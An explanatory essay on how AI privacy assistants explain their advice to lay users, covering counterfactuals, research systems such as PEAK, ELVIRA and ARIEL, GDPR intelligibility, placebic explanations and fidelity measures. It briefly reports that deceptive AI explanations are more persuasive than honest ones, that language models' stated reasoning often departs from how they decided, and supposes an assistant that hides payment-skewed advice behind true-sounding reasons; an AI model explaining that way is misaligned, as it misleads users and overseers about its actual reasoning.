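To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for the smallest change that would have led to a different result. With only four factors, it can try all 15 combinations of changes. Nine of them turn the assistant's "deny" into "allow", but seven of those include a change that is not needed. The remaining two are minimal:

- Without the advertising purpose, the score falls to −0.2 and the probability of "deny" to 0.45, as in the storm-alert request.
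- With an approximate location and no earlier refusals, the score falls to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33.

If "smallest" means the fewest changes, the answer is to remove the advertising purpose. Sandra Wachter, who had argued against a right to explanation, helped introduce counterfactuals as a way to explain a result without describing the inside of the model. Ayci, Özgür and colleagues point out in *PEAK* (2023) that one case can have several counterfactuals, and that it can be hard to decide which to show.

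The choice of counterfactual depends partly on who can act on it. Only the weather company can drop the advertising. The woman can share a less exact location, since Android offers two versions of the permission. According to *PrivacyAssist*, one is accurate to 3 to 5 metres and the other to between 700 metres and a kilometre. But sharing an approximate location alone leaves the score at 0.2, so the advice would still be "deny". She also can't undo her earlier refusals, so no counterfactual lets her change the advice by herself. The one about advertising is still useful, because she learns from it what to look for in another weather app.

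### Explaining why a photo is private

Raw attributions are hard to read when a model has many factors. Ayci and colleagues tried to solve this with PEAK, an assistant that classifies a photo as private or public before its owner shares it online and explains the result through topics such as "Child" or "Nature".

The researchers used 32,000 photos from a public collection in which people had labelled each image as private or public. A photo counted as private if even one person had labelled it private. Commercial image-recognition software gave each photo 20 descriptive tags, and another program grouped tags that tended to appear together into 20 topics, which the researchers named by hand. They then trained a random forest to predict the label from the topics alone. It was 88% accurate on the 5,000 photos kept for testing.

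PEAK calculates the Shapley value of each topic. With 20 topics there are more than a million possible sets to compare, so it uses a faster method designed for models made of trees. It then converts the values into shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and picks one of four sentence patterns:

- If one topic has a share above 0.7, the explanation names only that topic.
- If there are topics with shares of at least 0.2 on both sides, it names the topics on each side and states which way the decision went.
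- If the topics on one side add up to at least 0.8, it names the top three.
- Otherwise the case counts as weak, and the explanation names the three topics with the largest shares.

The user sees a short sentence and a circle for each topic containing the relevant tags. One photo, for example, was public because it related to "Design", even though it also related to "Child", which pointed towards private.

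If the weather assistant used the same rules, the three factors in favour of refusal would make up 88% of the total. The woman would read that the advice was due to the advertising purpose, her earlier refusals and the precise location. This explanation is easy to understand, but it omits her daily use of the app and does not show that removing the advertising purpose alone would have changed the result.

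PEAK's explanations also omit some of the factors the model used. The model may classify a photo as public partly because the photo is unrelated to a certain topic, but PEAK leaves out such reasons because Ayci and colleagues thought users would find them confusing. Fidelity concerns how much an explanation can omit and still be accurate.

In an online study, 45 people rated explanations of 14 photos on a scale from 1 to 5, after 12 others were excluded for failing attention checks. The average was 3.88 for sufficient detail, 3.62 for satisfaction and 3.8 for understanding why the photo was private or public. Ratings were lower for private photos. Participants strongly agreed that the explanation was understandable in more than half of the answers about public photos, compared with about 30% for private ones. The average for understanding also fell to 3.47 when some topics suggested that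 a photo was private and others that it was public.

This is moderately encouraging, but users most need help with private photos and mixed signals. The study had no group that saw the classification without an explanation, and participants reported whether they understood, but their understanding was not tested. The participants were also unusual, as 40 of the 45 were under 35 and about three quarters had a degree.

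### Explaining a compromise between several people

A group photo raises a different problem, because the people in it may disagree about who should see it. Mosca and Such built an assistant called ELVIRA that recommends a compromise and explains it. ELVIRA draws its explanations from the same comparisons that lead to the recommendation, so it doesn't need a post-hoc method.

Suppose Alice wants to post a photo of herself with Bob and Charlie, and each of the three has a preferred audience. ELVIRA scores those three audiences, and a compromise between them, for each person. The score depends on how well the audience suits the person's wishes, with close friends counting for more than distant acquaintances. It also depends on how well the audience fits the person's values, such as getting their own way, pleasing others or protecting everyone's security. ELVIRA then adds the three people's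 scores to get a total for each audience.

ELVIRA then tests every candidate audience. It recommends the one that no one would reject, provided that no other audience has a higher total and no other audience with at least the same total fits people's values better. In the worked example, Alice's own choice has a total of −35 and the compromise has a total of 31.5.

The answers can be used in two kinds of explanation. A general explanation gives the advantages of the compromise. A contrastive explanation compares the compromise with what Alice wanted, and might include the fact that her own choice would not make the others happy.

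In a first study, 64 people each judged three invented conflicts and saw the recommendation with a general explanation, with a contrastive one and with none. They rated both kinds of explanation above the bare recommendation on every question, with no significant difference between the two overall. People leaned towards the general explanation when the recommendation matched their own wish and towards the contrastive one when it didn't. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only one of the eight questions and only the first preference was statistically significant.

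Mosca and Such nevertheless built the final version around that pattern, which is sensible. If the woman with the weather app was about to tap "Allow", she would probably want to know what is wrong with doing so, but if she was going to refuse anyway, a sentence confirming her reasons may be enough.

The second study compared ELVIRA with three simpler systems, using 335 people split into four groups. Participants were significantly more likely to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of a system based only on people's wishes or one that let the uploader decide. They were about as likely to accept recommendations from a system based only on values, but only ELVIRA had a positive average on every question about satisfaction with the information the system provided. Because acceptance was similar for these two systems, the difference in satisfaction between them is probably due in part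 to the explanation.

ELVIRA takes several people's wishes as given and explains why a compromise is fair to them. As Ayci and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why a photo is private.

### Reasons written by language models

PEAK and ELVIRA fill in fixed sentence patterns, so their developers know every kind of statement a user might read. An assistant built on a language model composes new text each time, so it is important to know what information the model was given.

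In the system that Groschupp and colleagues tested, the model receives the user's privacy statement and the facts of the request, which can include the app's description, screenshots and what the user has just been doing. The model also draws on what it learned in training, such as what a weather app needs to work.

The model might give the woman this reason: "You said you dislike advertising, this request is for advertising, and a weather app works just as well if you type in your city." She can check the first part against her own statement and the second against the request. The third comes from the model's general knowledge, so she can't check it against either one.

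After reading the reasons, participants in the study agreed with 73% of the 1,298 decisions they reviewed. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the model had refused something they would have allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had allowed something they would have refused. Written reasons thus seem better at persuading people to be cautious than to share. But participants judged each decision and its reason together, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of the reasons on their own.

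Showing the model's confidence next to the reason works with some models but not others. Groschupp and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. For GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's older models, this probability tended to rise with the share of people who had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1 showed no such relationship, and GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities.

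### Tying the reason to a past decision

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* warns that the reasoning a language model writes down often does not match how it reached its answer. It describes ARIEL, a system that leaves the final decision to fixed rules.

ARIEL describes every request by the type of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose and conditions. A language model ranks the possible values, for example from less to more sensitive data. ARIEL then looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect. It infers that the user would accept the new request if she accepted a more intrusive one, and would refuse it if she refused a less intrusive one. For example, a user who let a bank have her full social security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose.

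Suppose the woman once refused to give the weather company her approximate location for advertising. If the company later asks for her precise location for the same purpose, only the type of data has changed, and the new request is more intrusive, so ARIEL would refuse it. It could cite the earlier refusal and the rule. If the company instead asked for her precise location for storm alerts, both the data and the purpose would be different. ARIEL would not use the old refusal and, without another suitable precedent, would pass the request to her.

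She could easily understand such an explanation and dispute it, for example by saying that the earlier refusal was a mistake or that her wishes have changed. Two parts of the process are harder to see. A language model produces the ranking, relying on general social norms when her past decisions do not settle the order. When precedents conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, so an explanation that cites only one precedent would hide the disagreement.

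The researchers tested ARIEL on people's answers to two earlier surveys, about smart-home assistants and student data. They compared it with a language model that saw the same past decisions and could also answer "undetermined". In the best case, ARIEL's error in recognising requests the user would accept, measured by the F1 score, was 40.6% lower. This result is not evidence of how well people understand the explanations.

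### Turning technical findings into plain warnings

The language model in *PrivacyAssist* compares an app's permissions, including those that Android grants automatically, with the developer's declaration. It also receives a description of the app and definitions of the permissions from a database, so it does not have to rely on its training. Another step then shortens its findings into a warning without technical terms.

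In one example, the Facebook app had permission to read the call log, but its developer had not declared that it collects call logs. The warning explains this clearly. The model also detected that Facebook had declared collecting several kinds of data, such as financial information, without a matching permission. In the plain-language warning, this became a statement that the app collects the data without the user's consent to access it on her device.

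The simplification made the warning easier to read but changed its legal meaning. The finding was about permissions, and a missing permission does not show that consent is missing. It may not even indicate a problem, since an app needs no special permission to store a card number that the user types in.

The same issue affects the system's main result, that only 16% of 2,347 Android apps were fully consistent. An app fails the test if it has permission to access data it has not declared, which is worrying, but also if it declares data it has no permission to access, which may be harmless.

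In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that would handle routine consent requests itself. It would cite the passages in the company's privacy policy that support each conclusion, and report how reliable its assessment is. If it could not interpret a policy, it would pass the request to the user and explain what was unclear and why that mattered for their preferences. Nobody has built or tested the agent yet. The design would at least fill a gap in the weather-app calculation, which doesn't account for who receives the data.

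Producing good explanations may reduce privacy. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) tested an assistant in a virtual-reality app store. The assistant made people pay more attention to privacy, although they still chose apps mainly for their looks, price and functions. It used GPT-4o, a large commercial model. The study notes a trade-off between such models, which tend to explain better, and small ones, which can run on the user's own device.

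A design like ARIEL's might ease this problem because it relies partly on fixed rules. ARIEL's advantage over the plain language model was larger with Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run locally, than with the large commercial models.

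## What makes an explanation adequate for a lay reader

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires a controller to communicate the information it owes people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" form, using clear and plain language, particularly when addressing a child. In their *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2018), the EU's data-protection authorities explained that "intelligible" means an average member of the intended audience should be able to understand the information.

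This standard depends on the audience. A supplier that sells an assistant to network engineers can write "coarse location" without explaining the term. The assistant on the woman's phone is for anyone who owns a phone, so its supplier has to write for people who have never thought about how a phone finds its position. Under the guidelines, a controller should use what it knows about its users to work out what they are likely to understand. If it is unsure, it can test the text on a panel of users.

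If a message is clear to 60% of users and baffling to the other 40%, the supplier could still argue that the average user understands it. The guidelines reduce this problem by telling controllers to take vulnerable people into account when they know that such people use the service, but the guidelines don't set a minimum share of users who must understand.

Article 12 covers only information that the controller is obliged to give. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to ordinary advice, so explaining that advice may be voluntary. But Recital 39 calls for plain language in any communication about the processing of personal data, so even a voluntary explanation should meet much the same standard.

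### Wording and layers

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gives more practical advice in its draft guidance on automated decisions, which Hogan Lovells reports recommends explaining a decision in two layers. The first layer states that the decision is automated and lists the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and which of her data were most relevant. She can then click through to a personal explanation of how the algorithm reached the result. The AP notes that technical transparency does not always make an explanation understandable.

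The draft also advises against variable names. A developer who displays the weather assistant's factors unedited might show the woman "prior_deny = 1", which is accurate but means nothing to her. The AP cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are unclear, and organisations should avoid them. The 2018 guidelines contain a similar warning.

That rule is harder for a privacy assistant to follow than for a lender. The lender knows what it did with an applicant's data, but the assistant often lacks information about what the weather company will do. "The company may share your location" is vague, because "may" could mean that sharing is rare, routine or unknown, but "The company shares your location" could be false. The supplier can avoid both problems by stating what it does not know, as in "The company does not state in its notice who else gets your location."

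Layered explanations also carry a risk because many people never open the second layer, so any fact that would change the woman's answer belongs in the first.

### Three tests

Good wording makes understanding more likely, but a supplier can only find out whether people understand by testing them. The legal standard translates fairly naturally into three questions:

- Can the reader say correctly which data and reasons mattered?
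- Can she act on the explanation, by changing a setting, refusing a request, withdrawing consent or contesting a decision?
- Does she follow good advice and reject bad advice?

The comprehension test comes directly from the word "intelligible". The action test follows from the CJEU's view that people need an explanation mainly so that they can contest a decision, and from the right to withdraw consent. The reliance test has less support in the GDPR's text, since no article obliges a supplier to make users sceptical of its product. The argument for it is that privacy advice is supposed to help people carry out their own wishes. Overreliance defeats that purpose because it means following advice that is wrong or does not fit those wishes.

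Explainable AI researchers have proposed similar criteria. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) cites a list by Hoffman and colleagues, which says an explanation should give a satisfying and complete understanding, be actionable, and indicate how reliable the system is. This list differs mainly in including "satisfying", which describes how the reader feels about the explanation.

Of the three, reliance is the easiest to measure badly, because the obvious figure is the share of recommendations that people accept. Suppose a supplier shows each tester 20 recommendations. Fifteen of them fit what the tester said she wanted beforehand, and five are deliberate mistakes. The supplier tries two explanations, with these invented results:

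| Explanation | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 95% | 16 of 20 |
| B | 13 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 70% | 17 of 20 |

A supplier that measured only acceptance would choose A by a wide margin, although people decide slightly better with B. Testers using B turned down two good recommendations, however, and in some settings that would matter more than the three mistakes they avoided. The supplier can weigh the two kinds of error only if it includes bad advice in the test.

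### Two explanations of the same advice

Here is a message that the weather-app assistant might show with its recommendation to refuse:

> "Our AI has analysed this request and found factors that may affect your privacy. Based on your profile (purpose_ads, loc_precise, prior_deny), we recommend: Deny. Confidence: 73%."

A supplier could defend every part of the explanation, because the assistant did analyse the request, those three factors did count towards refusal, and 73% is the right number. But if a tester read it and was asked why the assistant advised refusal, she could answer only "for my privacy". She would probably take the 73% for the chance that the app is dangerous, and she would not know what she loses by refusing.

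A better first layer would be:

> "We suggest refusing because this app requests your exact location for advertising. Without the advertising, we would not suggest refusing. If you refuse, you can still get a forecast by typing in a city. This advice is our guess at what you would choose. We have not checked what the company does with your location. You can change your answer later in Settings."

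A link marked "Why?" could open the second layer:

> "The advertising counted most. The exact location and your earlier refusals also counted towards refusing, and your daily use of the app counted against it. We would have given the same advice to someone who had never refused a request."

The difference matters most when the assistant is wrong. Suppose it misreads the separate request for storm alerts as a request for advertising, and advises the woman to refuse when it should have advised her to accept. The better message mentions advertising, but the weather company's text on the screen mentions storm alerts, so she can see the mismatch and ignore the advice. With the poor message she would probably miss the error, because its only mention of advertising is a variable name in brackets.

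The better message still has weaknesses. At about 60 words, it is long for a box that people have to get past to see the weather. It also helps with the storm-alert mistake only if she reads both texts. A user test could show whether people would read both.

### Explanations that reassure without informing

Studies of privacy assistants often ask people whether they were satisfied with an explanation or felt they understood it, as the studies of PEAK and ELVIRA did. But people may give good ratings to explanations that contain no information.

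In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a person asked to jump the queue for a photocopier and gave no reason, a real reason, or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one. It worked no better than giving no reason when the person had many pages to copy, which suggests that people examine reasons more closely when more is at stake.

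Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They called an explanation without information "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanation, one got a placebic explanation and one got a real explanation. According to the abstract, placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those of real ones. For the weather assistant, a placebic explanation would be "We recommend refusing because this suits your privacy needs."

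The experiment, with 30 people in three groups, is too small to establish that the two kinds work equally well, and later results are mixed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw a bogus explanation were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues ran an image-recognition experiment in which participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

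A likely reason for the difference is that people are put off by a visibly odd explanation but overlook a bland one. That would be a problem for privacy advice, which is usually worded blandly.

Scores on knowledge tests can differ between informative explanations and placebic ones, which say nothing new about the system's reasoning, even when ratings do not. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which people solved chess puzzles. Those who received informative explanations scored significantly better on tests than those who received placebic ones.

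Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people can act. In a study at Penn State, a mock-up of a film recommendation site merely suggested that users could customise their privacy settings. This increased their sense of control and eased their privacy concerns, even though they did not have to adjust anything. If a supplier added "You are always in control of your data" to its assistant, its ratings might well rise even though the woman could do no more than before. A proper action test would measure whether she could turn the location permission off again when asked.

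*Trust Me on This* (2026) measured how explanations changed people's trust in answers from AI systems that look up documents before they respond. Participants' trust did not always match the objective quality of the answers. They relied heavily on what they already knew about the topic, and few people know much about what an app does with their location.

### What people can repeat in their own words

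Seymour and Such went further than ratings in their survey of people in the UK who owned a voice assistant such as Alexa. They received 1,314 responses and analysed 1,290. Each participant read about one of three fictional assistants: one worked offline, one connected to its maker's online services, and one also connected to other companies' services. Every description explained how the assistant worked, and some added information about its reliability (which the researchers called "trust"), privacy, security or a combination of these, which made 24 versions.

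Participants who read the privacy information were less worried than those who read about reliability or security instead. They rated a privacy breach as less likely than the reliability group did, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. This is surprising because, in the version with outside companies, participants learned that the assistant sent recordings to its provider's servers and that a misheard command could send a user's address and card details to the wrong company.

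Seymour and Such suggest that the risks may have been milder than people expected, or that people were comforted to see that someone had considered the risks. The privacy information may also have alarmed people less than the other kinds did, since they found no significant difference between participants who received it and those who read only how the assistant worked. Whichever explanation is right, a drop in concern is weak evidence of understanding.

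Participants then had to explain the assistant in at least 150 characters, as if to a friend or relative, and could reread the description while doing so. The researchers analysed 400 of these answers. Nearly all included at least one point from the description, and very few contained errors.

But people left out the risks they were least likely to know already. About a sixth of the participants had read about "skill squatting", in which someone gives an add-on the same spoken name as a genuine one to commit fraud or collect personal data, but none of the answers mentioned it. Seymour and Such think people tend to omit ideas that are new to them. Other participants used the word "algorithm" for whatever they could not describe.

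A supplier that uses this method should therefore count missing reasons as well as errors. A tester who writes "it stops apps from invading my privacy" about the weather assistant has made no factual mistake, but she has left out advertising and location. The supplier also needs to decide in advance which points she must include. For the weather app, a reasonable minimum would be the exact location, the advertising purpose and that the advice is a prediction of what she would choose.

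### What acceptance figures show

*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known field test of a permission assistant, in this case one that matches each user to a typical profile. Seventy-two people took part, using their own Android phones. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), an article from the researchers' own university, Carnegie Mellon, 49 of them had the assistant and 23 did not.

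Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. The researchers then sent daily messages encouraging them to review their settings, and the users changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

The reversal figure is more informative than the acceptance figure. People received repeated reminders to reconsider and engaged with them substantially, so it is hard to attribute the low reversal figure to inertia alone. Most of the advice probably suited them. But the study cannot show what explanations contributed, because it compared people who had an assistant with people who had none.

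The advice also came from an unusual group. *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016), an earlier draft, describes the 84 people whose choices the researchers used to build the profiles. All had "rooted" phones, meaning they had removed the usual restrictions on changing the system software. Seventy-eight were men, and the median age was 23. One of them still had trouble with the phrase "Consumer Tracking / Profiling", which the researchers used as a label for an app's purpose. If someone who modifies their own phone has trouble with this label, many ordinary users will too.

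An acceptance rate means less if people readily accept bad advice. *The Effects of Nudging a Privacy Setting Suggestion Algorithm's Outputs* (Nakamura, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reported that the 552 people in the 2018 experiment were highly accepting even of random suggestions, though less so than of suggestions the researchers had deliberately skewed.

The way Löbner and colleagues counted acceptance helps explain the result. Participants could change any predicted answer, and acceptance was the share they left unchanged. Someone who scrolled to the end without reading would have accepted 100% of the predictions, so the figure does not distinguish agreement from indifference.

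Still, people accepted random suggestions somewhat less often, so at least some were paying attention. A consistent push towards sharing seems harder to notice than random answers, perhaps because the biased answers still agree with each other. Such a push is the more realistic danger, since a supplier with a motive to mislead would skew its advice in one direction.

This experiment makes the 78.7% in the field study less impressive. Liu and colleagues had the advantage of studying real apps on real phones, while Nakamura and colleagues used a questionnaire that had no effect on anyone's data. But the field study had no group that received random or skewed recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the 78.7% reflects good advice.

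### Whether explanations mainly raise acceptance

Some evidence supports the gloomy view that explanations mainly persuade people to accept the advice. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of software that searches for the best settings for a task. Explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language all raised trust scores above the baseline. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the even more worrying result stated in its title.

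Permission requests are an older example. Liu and colleagues' draft cites research by Tan and colleagues on iPhone apps, in which developers explained only 19% of requests. Users did not really understand these explanations, but they were more likely to grant the requests that had them. More recently, participants in Groschupp and colleagues' study often preferred a language model's decision to their own after reading the model's reason for it.

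But the effect depends on what the explanation says and how it says it. The same draft cites a study by Shih and colleagues that found the opposite of Tan's result. People shared more when a request had no explanation, and vague explanations made them less willing to share. In the voice-assistant survey, information about reliability made people more concerned. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition. People also distrusted the worst of the study's three classifiers whichever explanation they saw, though it was so bad that its mistakes were hard to miss.

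Liu and colleagues' data show how much an explanation's content can affect users' decisions. Their permission manager told users the likely purpose of some requests. Users denied 25% of permissions for targeted advertising, about 18% for consumer tracking, 13% for the app's own functions and 10% for social networking.

The draft also reports that users denied 13.5% of permission requests overall when they saw a purpose and 20% when they didn't, but this difference may reflect the kind of permission more than any effect of the explanation. The researchers did not choose at random which requests would show a purpose. One appeared for 42.5% of apps that requested the camera but only 8.6% of those that requested location, and users allowed camera access about 95% of the time with or without a stated purpose.

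On balance, the gloomy view is fair for vague explanations, which people tend to either accept without thought or dismiss. It is much less accurate when an explanation includes a concrete fact that the reader may dislike. For example, a reader who is told that her data will be used "for advertising" has a reason to refuse that she would not get from "to improve your experience".

Design doesn't encourage and discourage disclosure equally well, though. Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues (2021) combined the results of earlier experiments on privacy nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer people without removing any option. The average effect on disclosure was small to medium, at about a third of a standard deviation. Nudges to disclose more worked better than nudges to disclose less. In Groschupp's study, however, the model's written reasons persuaded people more often towards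 caution. The two studies measured different things, but a supplier should not count on its honest warnings being as effective as the weather company's persuasion.

Researchers now have better ways to detect overreliance than asking people how much they trust a system. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant worked under one of five conditions and judged whether the AI's answer was correct, with a bonus to encourage careful judgement. Participants also rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Researchers can use both measures to see when an explanation raises trust in wrong answers.

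This design is harder to copy for privacy advice, which seldom has a correct answer that a researcher can look up. Researchers could plant factual errors, such as storm alerts labelled as advertising. For advice whose only flaw is that it doesn't fit a person's wishes, they would have to give her enough time and information to form those wishes, then record them before showing her the assistant's suggestion.

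In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people valued detailed explanations for their transparency, but too much text or too many numbers tired and confused them. Novices responded better to stories and examples, while experts wanted technical detail and signs of how reliable the model was. The evidence is limited because the sample was moderate in size and participants reported their own trust.

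Liu and colleagues' permission manager showed how often each app had used its access in the past week. Nine of ten interviewees found this helpful, and one called the number of times an app had looked up his location "pretty crazy". Anyone can understand a count like this without knowing how the assistant works.

### Children

When the reader is a child, the average member of the audience is a child of about the same age, so the explanation has to use different words and mention different consequences. For example, "precise location" could become "exactly where you are, even at home or at school".

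The recommended action also has to change when the reader is a child. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of her data only from the age of 16, or from a lower age of at least 13 if her country has set one. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent. An assistant that advises an eleven-year-old to accept the storm-alert request therefore needs to tell her what the app would learn about her and that she should get a parent, and to give the parent the full facts about the request.

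A nudge can steer young users towards the safe option without explaining the risk. *Exploring Nudge Designs to Help Adolescent SNS Users* (Masaki, Shibata and colleagues, 2020) surveyed high-school and university students about nine risky situations on social networks and found that nudges could reduce potentially risky choices. That may be enough for refusals, but a teenager who avoids a risk because of a nudge may not recognise it in another app that has no nudge.

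### People who read with difficulty

A supplier cannot assume that every phone user reads easily. Under the GDPR, a controller may give the information orally if the person asks for this and has proved their identity by other means. It may also combine the information with standardised icons.

A map pin shows the woman that a request concerns location, but not who wants her location or why. A phone can read the message aloud, but a listener can't glance back at a sentence she missed, and a second layer is much harder to use by ear. The spoken version should therefore be shorter than the written one and start with the reason: "This app wants to know where you are so that it can show you adverts. We suggest saying no."

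Testing also needs to change, because a test that asks for 150 written characters would mostly measure how well these users write. The supplier could instead ask them to answer aloud or show on the phone what they would do next.

### People who want no explanation

Some people install an assistant because they don't want to read about permissions. The GDPR requires the controller to provide information but doesn't require anyone to read it. Articles 13 and 14 do not let people waive the information in advance, but a supplier can respect their wish not to read it by putting the details behind a link they never have to open.

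Even willing users sometimes skip explanations. Some participants in *Trust Me on This* dismissed or overlooked them when they felt sure of their own knowledge. An important fact is therefore safest in the wording of the choice itself. Unlike "Deny (recommended)", a button marked "Refuse location for adverts" gives a reason that users can hardly avoid seeing.

A user who ignores the explanation usually comes to little harm if the AI has advised her to refuse a request for her personal data. If the advice is to accept, she must still be shown the facts about the request, because her consent has to be informed.

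Automatic refusals need a record that the user can open later. Even someone who never looks at explanations will want one when her glucose monitor fails to sound an alarm. She will need to find out quickly that the assistant switched off Bluetooth and how to turn it back on.

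## Fidelity to the model and ease of understanding

Fidelity, which researchers also call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reports what the model did. People can understand an explanation even if it misreports the calculation behind the advice. Tests of comprehension, action and reliance might not reveal this, because they measure what readers do with the text.

Fidelity is easily confused with accuracy, which is whether the model's output is right. If the assistant misclassifies the storm-alert request as advertising and gives that as its reason for advising refusal, the advice is wrong but the explanation has perfect fidelity.

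Completeness is how much of the calculation the explanation includes. "The advertising purpose added 1.2 points" is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the other four numbers.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. "Weather companies often sell location data" is a plausible reason to refuse, but the assistant has no factor for what a company sells, so this can't be why it recommended refusal. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on a system's own decision process from "post-hoc rationalisation", and warns that users may be unable to tell the difference.

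### Measuring fidelity on the weather app

One way to measure fidelity is to treat the explanation as a rule, apply it to many cases and count how often it gives the same result as the model:

fidelity = cases in which the rule and the model agree / all cases

The weather assistant has four yes-or-no factors, so there are 16 possible combinations. It recommends refusal in seven of them.

The rule "deny if the purpose is advertising" matches the assistant's recommendation in 13 of the 16 combinations (81%), six with advertising and seven without. In the two mismatches with advertising, the assistant doesn't recommend refusal because the location is approximate and the woman has not refused similar requests. In the one mismatch without advertising, it recommends refusal because the location is precise, she has refused similar requests and she doesn't use the app daily.

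A longer rule is "deny if the purpose is advertising and the location is precise or you refused before". It matches the model in 15 of 16 cases, or 94%, and misses only the case where the model recommends denial although the purpose is not advertising.

The 81% is less impressive than it sounds. A rule that never predicted refusal would match in nine cases, or 56%.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a different measure, precision, for explanations that state sufficient conditions for a result. Precision counts only the cases that meet the rule's conditions:

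precision = cases in which the rule applies and the model agrees / cases in which the rule applies

The table compares both measures for the two rules above and two alternatives.

| The assistant recommends refusal if ... | Fidelity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| the purpose is advertising | 13 of 16 (81%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| the purpose is advertising and the location is precise | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
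| the purpose is advertising, and the location is precise or she refused before | 15 of 16 (94%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| at least two of these hold: advertising, precise location, earlier refusals | 15 of 16 (94%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

The two rules with 81% fidelity mislead people in different ways. Someone who has learned that the assistant advises against sharing data for advertising will expect a warning about every advertising request. If a shopping app then asks for her approximate location for advertising, and she has never refused a similar request, the assistant doesn't advise her to refuse. She could easily conclude that the app has no advertising purpose and share data she would rather have kept private.

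If she has instead learned that the assistant objects to advertising combined with a precise location, her only errors will be failures to expect a warning. These are less harmful because she still gets each warning, along with an explanation of it.

So the short advertising rule can mislead her about future requests, and if the supplier gives her a rule, it should be the longer one. The percentages make the difference look larger than it is for this woman, though. Whenever she has refused similar requests, the condition "precise or you refused before" is met and both rules make the same predictions, so the longer rule helps her only with kinds of request she has never refused.

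The supplier can also use the first layer to explain only the current request, without stating a general rule. "Without the advertising, we would not suggest refusing" is exactly true of this request and implies little about others. Readers will probably generalise from it anyway, which is a good reason to put the longer rule behind the "Why?" link.

Fidelity and simplicity don't always conflict. The rule that counts to two is easier to remember than the longer advertising rule and matches the assistant's recommendations just as often. A supplier should therefore try better wording before it gives up fidelity. However, the counting rule makes one error, on the storm-alert request, which has a precise location and earlier refusals but no advertising. The rule predicts refusal, while the assistant recommends acceptance. If the weather company sends that request next, the rule will be wrong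 the first time she uses it.

These percentages also treat all 16 combinations as equally common. If 90% of requests were for advertising and each of the other factors were still present half the time, the fidelity of the short advertising rule would fall to 76% and that of the longer one would rise to 99%. A supplier should calculate fidelity from the requests that people actually receive.

### When an omission becomes a misstatement

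In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a clear account of a calculation that never took place, such as an "equal weighting", is not enough. But the law also requires the explanation to be concise, so the controller has to leave some things out.

The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had been more explicit about fidelity. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan quotes the Advocate General's opinion that a person should be able to check for "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. Loredan also argues that simple language should not make an explanation less precise or relevant.

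*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is much more critical of the law. Citing a 2017 article by Edwards and Veale, it argues that legal rights to explanation offer weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. That worry was reasonable in 2017, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". The criticism still has some force when applied to enforcement, because people entitled to a faithful explanation usually cannot test whether they have received one.

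According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Edwards and Veale also argued that an accurate account of which factors mattered is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

How much a supplier may omit should depend on whether the reader would draw a false conclusion from the explanation and might act differently because of it. The percentage of cases in which the explanation matches the model can't settle this, because the right to an explanation concerns one result about one person. A rule that matches the model in 94% of cases could still be wrong in that person's case.

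By this test, the supplier can leave the woman's daily use of the weather app out of the first layer. She might wrongly think that every factor favoured refusal, but the advice and her likely answer would be the same. The explanation "We suggest refusing because you refused similar requests" is worse, because she would wrongly conclude that clearing her history would change the advice.

An explanation can also be misleading even if everything in it is true. Suppose the assistant scores apps more leniently when their makers pay the assistant's supplier, and it recommends that a user accept, explaining that "you use this app every day". Her daily use did affect the recommendation, but she would probably treat the advice differently if she knew about the payment, so leaving it out is a misstatement.

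A supplier cannot know what each reader will conclude from an explanation, but it can get a rough idea by showing the explanation to testers and asking them to predict the assistant's advice on several new requests. If most of them expect a warning about the shopping app, the text has misled them, even if its author never meant to state a rule.

### Methods that disagree and methods that suppliers can manipulate

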